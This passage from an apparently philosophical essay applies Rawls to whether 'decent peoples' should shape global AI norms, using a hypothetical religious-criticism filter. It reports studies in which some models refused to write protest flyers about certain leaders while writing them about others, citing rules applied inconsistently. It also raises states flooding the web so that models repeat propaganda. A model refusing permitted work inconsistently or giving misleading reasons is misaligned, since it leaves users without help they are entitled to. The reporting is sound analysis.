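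A better defence is that refusing (b) does not leave users with a neutral assistant, because the assistant keeps the provider's own values. Wightman and colleagues found that the models matched better-educated, higher-income Europeans more closely than others, and matched Muslims worst of all the social groups studied. The gap was modest, 0.035 below average on a scale from 0 to 1, but a Muslim country could reasonably ask for a closer match.

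A government's version would not necessarily be better. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested models in the main languages of six countries and found that some domestic models were much less accurate than foreign ones. In any case, (b) is the wrong remedy for a foreign bias. If an assistant explains Islam badly, the provider can improve the explanation and include the reasons that thoughtful Muslims give for staying in the faith. This gives every user more information, while (b) denies some users what they ask for.

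The rulers could reply that presenting both sides already treats faith as a matter of personal choice, which is a liberal idea. They would be partly right, but the assistant would only have to answer when someone asked. It would not have to raise the subject or recommend leaving. A people that guarantees freedom of thought has already accepted that its members may ask.

The remaining defence is that the notice and access to other systems reduce the harm. A notice does help, as OpenAI's notices in ChatGPT do, because users learn from it that there is a restriction they can object to. A general description on a website would help the doubter much less, since the doubter may never see it, though the bodies that represent each group could study it.

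But a notice does not supply the missing arguments, so its value depends on whether the user can find them elsewhere. Another assistant is an alternative only if it is legal, affordable and works well in the user's language. Educated people in the capital may have such an assistant long before a villager who speaks a minority language does. Rawls's criteria do not guarantee this access, since a decent people may censor foreign material. The right to emigrate does not make up for the lack of access, because people should not have to leave their country to read an argument.

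If (b) applied to everyone and most people had no other good source, it would wrong the doubter even though it met Rawls's criteria. A version that each user could turn off would wrong no one. A provider is most likely to face a case between these two, in which the law requires the omission but other systems remain available. The government would still wrong the doubter, though less seriously, and the provider would be partly responsible. The provider could defend taking part if doing so made the restriction narrower, for instance by ensuring that the assistant still explained other religions fully to anyone who asked.

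The provider would also have to make sure nobody could trace these questions to the people who asked them. If the government could obtain the records, (b) would enable it to do what (c) proposed, and a doubter who saw the notice would have reason to fear that officials knew what he had asked.

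## Should decent peoples share in writing AI norms that apply everywhere?

A local norm in Kazanistan affects the people who live there, but a shared norm would also affect people elsewhere. Suppose Kazanistan asks that AI systems everywhere decline to criticise Islam, and other governments agree. A student in Brisbane might then ask an assistant for help with an essay on arguments against religious belief and be refused. Kazanistan's government has to hear its own members and answer their objections, but it owes the student no reply because she belongs to none of the groups it consults.

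Most of Rawls's reasons for deferring to a decent people don't support giving it a say in AI norms that apply everywhere. He wants such a people to decide its own future and its members to take part in their own culture, and neither aim gives Kazanistan a claim to decide what an Australian reads. But he also holds that peoples in good standing are equals. Since shared norms would bind Kazanistan too, it can reasonably expect, as an equal, to help write them.

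Pogge's and Beitz's objection to making peoples the parties applies to both countries. No one at the negotiations would speak for the non-Muslim in Kazanistan as an individual. The student's government might accept the rule in return for Kazanistan's help against cyberattacks. That trade could benefit Australia as a whole but take from the student something she would never have given up.

### What survives if every people must agree

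Suppose that a shared norm needs the consent of every people. An invented set of proposals shows what would happen.

| Proposed shared norm | Liberal peoples | Kazanistan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help plan a massacre | Accept | Accepts | Adopted |
| Explain the arguments against any religion if a user asks | Accept | Rejects | No shared norm |
| Decline to criticise any religion | Reject | Accepts | No shared norm |
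| Give free medical advice to users in poor countries | Divided | Accepts | No shared norm |

Kazanistan and the liberal peoples each have a veto, so Kazanistan can block a shared norm that protects users but can't impose one that restricts them. Shared norms can therefore protect liberty only as far as the least liberal member accepts. Where there is no shared norm, each provider decides, or each government decides within its own borders. The student would still get her answer if her provider chose to give it, but she would have no guarantee of getting it.

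Each additional party makes agreement harder. If 20 peoples each had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others, all 20 would accept only about 36 per cent of proposals. If there were 193 parties, the membership of the United Nations, all of them would accept about one proposal in 20,000. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because real governments bargain with and copy one another, but a larger group can never agree on more than a smaller group within it would.

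Gabriel describes a similar trade-off when he asks which human rights AI should follow. Negative rights, which forbid people to harm others, have wide support, but they only rule out some actions and don't settle which goals a system should put first. Positive rights, such as claims to health care or education, give designers more guidance but have much less support in practice. The proposals about the massacre and the medical advice fit this pattern.

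Freedom of expression is mainly a negative right, since it forbids interference, yet Rawls leaves it off his list of human rights. He includes the means of subsistence, which is partly a positive right. Whether a decent people would refuse a right therefore depends on what the right protects, and an agreement with decent peoples might contain more about welfare and less about speech than Gabriel's contrast between negative and positive rights suggests.

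Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) accept a thin list on purpose. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, they propose that AI systems should respect negative rights, starting with those that already have wide consensus, such as life and property. A convention would describe the rights, and a system of adjudication would decide whether a behaviour complied with them. Developers would then train AI systems to predict these decisions and discard any plan that would break the rules. The proposal leaves a system's positive goals to others. This is a sensible way to stop an autonomous system from injuring someone, but a convention about life and property would not help the student get an answer.

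Governments can also reach agreement by choosing words that each of them reads differently. Kazanistan, for example, could sign a principle of fairness in good faith and keep its religious test for office. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what these principles mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

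### Restrictions that already cross borders

The student may already be getting refusals that no government negotiated. The best evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The Board is a body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust. The Board's researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

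The researchers wrote seven requests and made each one about four targets in every place, such as a named leader or the government in general. Two requests asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for content that justified or depicted violence. The researchers repeated each query five times and obtained 13,524 responses out of a possible 14,000. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address and reached the models through servers mainly in the United States, so the speech laws of the five restrictive places did not apply to them.

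| Request | Refusals about permissive places | Refusals about restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Material about violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the difference for flyers and limericks was statistically significant. It was large for some models and absent for others. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote flyers against Donald Trump and Charles III in all five attempts for each. It refused all five times for Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Some of these refusals cited a general rule against targeting political leaders, which the model had not applied to Trump or Charles.

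The Board could not determine the cause. It lists three possible causes, which are biases in training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and deliberate restrictions by companies. It also warns that models' own explanations are unreliable. Concern for users' safety could also account for part of the gap. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and handing out such a flyer is far more dangerous in Thailand than in Chile. When models advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 per cent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places.

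Taiwan has strong protections for speech, but its refusal rate for flyers and limericks was still the fifth highest of the ten. This also complicates the idea that models simply follow local law. Models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, perhaps because of China's influence or just because much of what people write about the island is controversial.

There is better evidence about what causes a related effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that about 1.6 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a small open model further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 examples, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable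 to China's government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese news about similar events had a weaker effect.

The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with more state control of the media. This is only a correlation, but together with the training experiment it is good evidence that censorship at home can change what a foreign company's model writes.

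It does not fully explain the Board's results. Waight and colleagues found the effect mainly when people used the language of the controlled media, while the Board asked its questions in English. A flattering answer also differs from a refusal. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report on both studies, gives an example. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

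Governments can also restrict models directly. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), explains that Chinese rules require generative AI providers to uphold "core socialist values" and, in effect, to keep politically sensitive material out of training data. Such rules may affect what DeepSeek's models write for users abroad but cannot explain why an American model refuses to mock the king of Thailand. The Board's study therefore shows a correlation between restrictions in one country and refusals elsewhere, but not that the restrictions cause the refusals.

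### Whether a decent people would be at fault

A decent people may seek influence abroad only if it respects the independence of other societies and their religious and civil liberties (p. 64). We can learn little from the Board's five restrictive places about whether decent peoples keep to this condition, since none of the five is on Förster's short list of real societies that meet Rawls's criteria. But those criteria would allow a decent people to have laws like theirs.

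Suppose Kazanistan punishes insults to its rulers, so its newspapers print mostly praise of them, and a foreign provider trains a model on those newspapers. The student asks about Kazanistan and gets a flattering answer. Kazanistan's government has not breached Rawls's condition, because it was not trying to influence her. The provider chose the data and is better placed to correct the result. Australia could also require providers to test for such effects without asking anything of Kazanistan.

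Kazanistan would be at fault if it produced the effect on purpose. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional but warn that states now have a reason to exploit it. Foreign readers can discount propaganda that a government publishes under its own name, but they cannot tell where the claims come from if the government floods the internet with unlabelled articles so that models will repeat them. Kazanistan would commit a clearer breach if it threatened to ban a provider unless the provider's systems refused, in every country, to criticise Islam.

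A people can openly propose the same rule to others and still be decent, since the others can refuse. Liberal peoples would have good reason to refuse, because Rawls counts their citizens' civil liberties among the interests their representatives must protect (p. 29).

### Who takes part at the United Nations

Real negotiations include many governments that Rawls would exclude. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations. Any UN member could take part, so a benevolent absolutism or an outlaw state had the same standing as a liberal democracy. UNESCO's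 member states likewise adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 without a test of how each was governed.

Human rights were on the agenda in Geneva but were not a condition of entry. The United Nations lists respect for human rights in the field of AI among the subjects the General Assembly assigned to the Dialogue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements submitted by Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. The statements from the European Union, Australia and Uruguay did refer to them. Japan is a liberal democracy, so the division does not simply follow the type of government.

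Governments agreed most readily on wider access to AI technology. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Critics of representing peoples would expect such a difference. Governments' support for wider access does not fit Gabriel's view that negative rights have wider support than positive ones, since a claim to technology and training is a positive one. But such a claim is easy to support before anyone has to pay for it.

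The Dialogue did not test whether governments could agree on norms. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces nothing binding and that governments do not negotiate the co-chairs' summary. No delegation had to accept or reject a sentence about whether an assistant may criticise a religion. Shared norms would begin to shrink only when someone proposed such a sentence for adoption.

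Smaller groups can go further because their members choose one another. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries, wants AI governance to be based on international human rights law, as Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish it. Neither group is what Rawls calls a Society of Peoples, which would include any society that proves to be decent.

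### Persons behind a veil

Gabriel considers an alternative in which individuals choose principles for AI behind a veil of ignorance. He thinks they would want AI to be safe from accidents and misuse, and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, because they value their own freedom. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of a principle against such gaps, AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

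These principles go beyond a list of negative rights, and they do not depend on what each government will accept. Gabriel also expects the parties to choose different principles for AI that serves one person, for a commercial service, and for a system that helps to run schools or hospitals.

He does not discuss the rule about criticising Islam, but the method can be applied to it. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a devout Muslim, a doubter or the student in Brisbane. Under the rule, the doubter and the student lose information they asked for. Without it, the devout Muslim may dislike what other people read, but she does not have to ask for it herself. A cautious party would probably reject the rule, unless there was strong evidence that criticism by AI leads to violence against believers.

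Nobody actually chooses behind a veil, so a philosopher or a company has to work out what the parties would choose. As in the earlier example with ten people, the result can depend on whether those parties avoid the worst outcome or seek the best average. Decent peoples could also object that the procedure treats all persons as free and equal from the start. The procedure is a good way to find out whether a proposed norm is unfair to someone, but it gives no one the authority to impose the result.

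### Asking people directly

Companies could instead ask real people. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts in *Positive Alignment*. In one, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had 1,000 people use an online platform to draft principles for a model. The model Anthropic trained on these principles showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well on other tests. But the participants were all Americans, so the exercise cannot show what people in other countries would accept.

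OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Where their views differed from its Model Spec, it changed some rules. It rejected other proposals, including one to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risks. Giving a reason for a refusal is closer to Rawls's idea of consultation than just collecting opinions, though the company still made the final decision.

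A sample of 1,000 people, drawn from the whole world in proportion to population, is far too small to represent every society. A country of ten million would supply about one person, who could hardly speak for both the majority and the religious minorities. A company could instead interview several hundred people in each country, with extra places for minorities, but it would then have to decide how much weight to give each country and group. It would also need to protect participants who could get into trouble for an honest answer.

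Direct consultation can nonetheless reach people whom governments ignore. A doubter in Kazanistan who would never admit his doubts to an official body might answer an anonymous survey. Companies could use such surveys to discover objections that no delegation would raise, even if the results were too uncertain to decide a norm by majority.

### The case for including decent peoples

A defender of Rawls can reply that all three procedures should be compared with how AI norms arise today. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, write that a handful of scientists largely determine the values of the leading models. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If decent peoples have no say, a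 few companies and two powerful states will probably take their place, rather than the world's individuals.

Many governments outside this small group want more influence. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) lists the exclusion of developing countries and the power of a few technology companies among the problems people hoped the Dialogue would address. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also stressed that a few wealthy countries or billionaires cannot determine AI's future alone, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

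Rawls's reasons for toleration support this reply. If liberal peoples wrote the shared norms alone, decent peoples might follow them only while they depended on foreign AI. They could later switch to other models or join an organisation with different rules. Norms they had helped to write would be more likely to last, and including them would show that liberal peoples regarded them as equals.

The argument from stability is strong, but it does not depend on decency. Shared rules about cyberattacks will fail if a powerful state ignores them, whether or not that state consults its members, so China's cooperation matters more than Kazanistan's. Only the argument from respect gives decent peoples a special claim, and it supports a right to be heard and to receive reasons more clearly than it supports a veto. Rawls thinks that consultation can give members of a decent people due respect even if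 they cannot block a decision. A decent people's government would therefore have difficulty insisting that respect for a people requires more.

Leaving out decent peoples would not produce agreement on a generous standard of free expression. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama compared the policies of five democratic jurisdictions and China, and ranked China last for protecting expression in AI. But they also criticise European law's vague duties to prevent harm to society, and American state laws against political deepfakes. Liberal peoples would still have to settle these disagreements if they wrote the norms alone.

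### Norms that leave room for liberty

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest limiting what any agreement may contain. They identify values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships and the ability to act for oneself. But they concede that some traditions rank these below collective stability or institutional authority. Because they do not expect a global consensus, they propose anchoring AI in values that "embrace, or at the very least do not preclude, liberty and pluralism". They admit that this is a choice of values and that no neutral standpoint is available.

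The two halves of that phrase set very different standards. Embracing pluralism might require AI systems everywhere to explain the arguments against any religion, and Kazanistan would refuse. The weaker standard would only forbid shared norms that prohibit such explanations everywhere. Kazanistan could accept it without changing its own institutions, since a decent people must already respect the liberties of other societies.

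This weaker standard would limit proposals from any people. The rules against planning a massacre and in favour of free medical advice would pass. The rule against criticising any religion would fail even if every government supported it, so the student's government could not give up her access to the arguments. Kazanistan's rulers might object that the rule protects believers' liberty. But believers can choose an assistant that avoids such criticism, while a rule for all systems would leave everyone else without a choice.

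Within this limit, decent peoples should share fully in writing norms about uses of AI that cross borders, such as attacks on hospitals or forged documents before an election. Their members can suffer from these uses as much as anyone else, and their governments may know about dangers that providers in California have overlooked. Decent peoples should have no power to restrict what people in other societies may ask or read. Liberal peoples should accept the same limit and not use shared norms to change a decent people's institutions.

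The limit would protect the student in Brisbane but not the doubter in Kazanistan, because it covers only shared norms. If it also covered local norms, it would forbid Kazanistan's filter wherever people had no other good source of the missing arguments. Decent peoples would then have much less reason to accept it.
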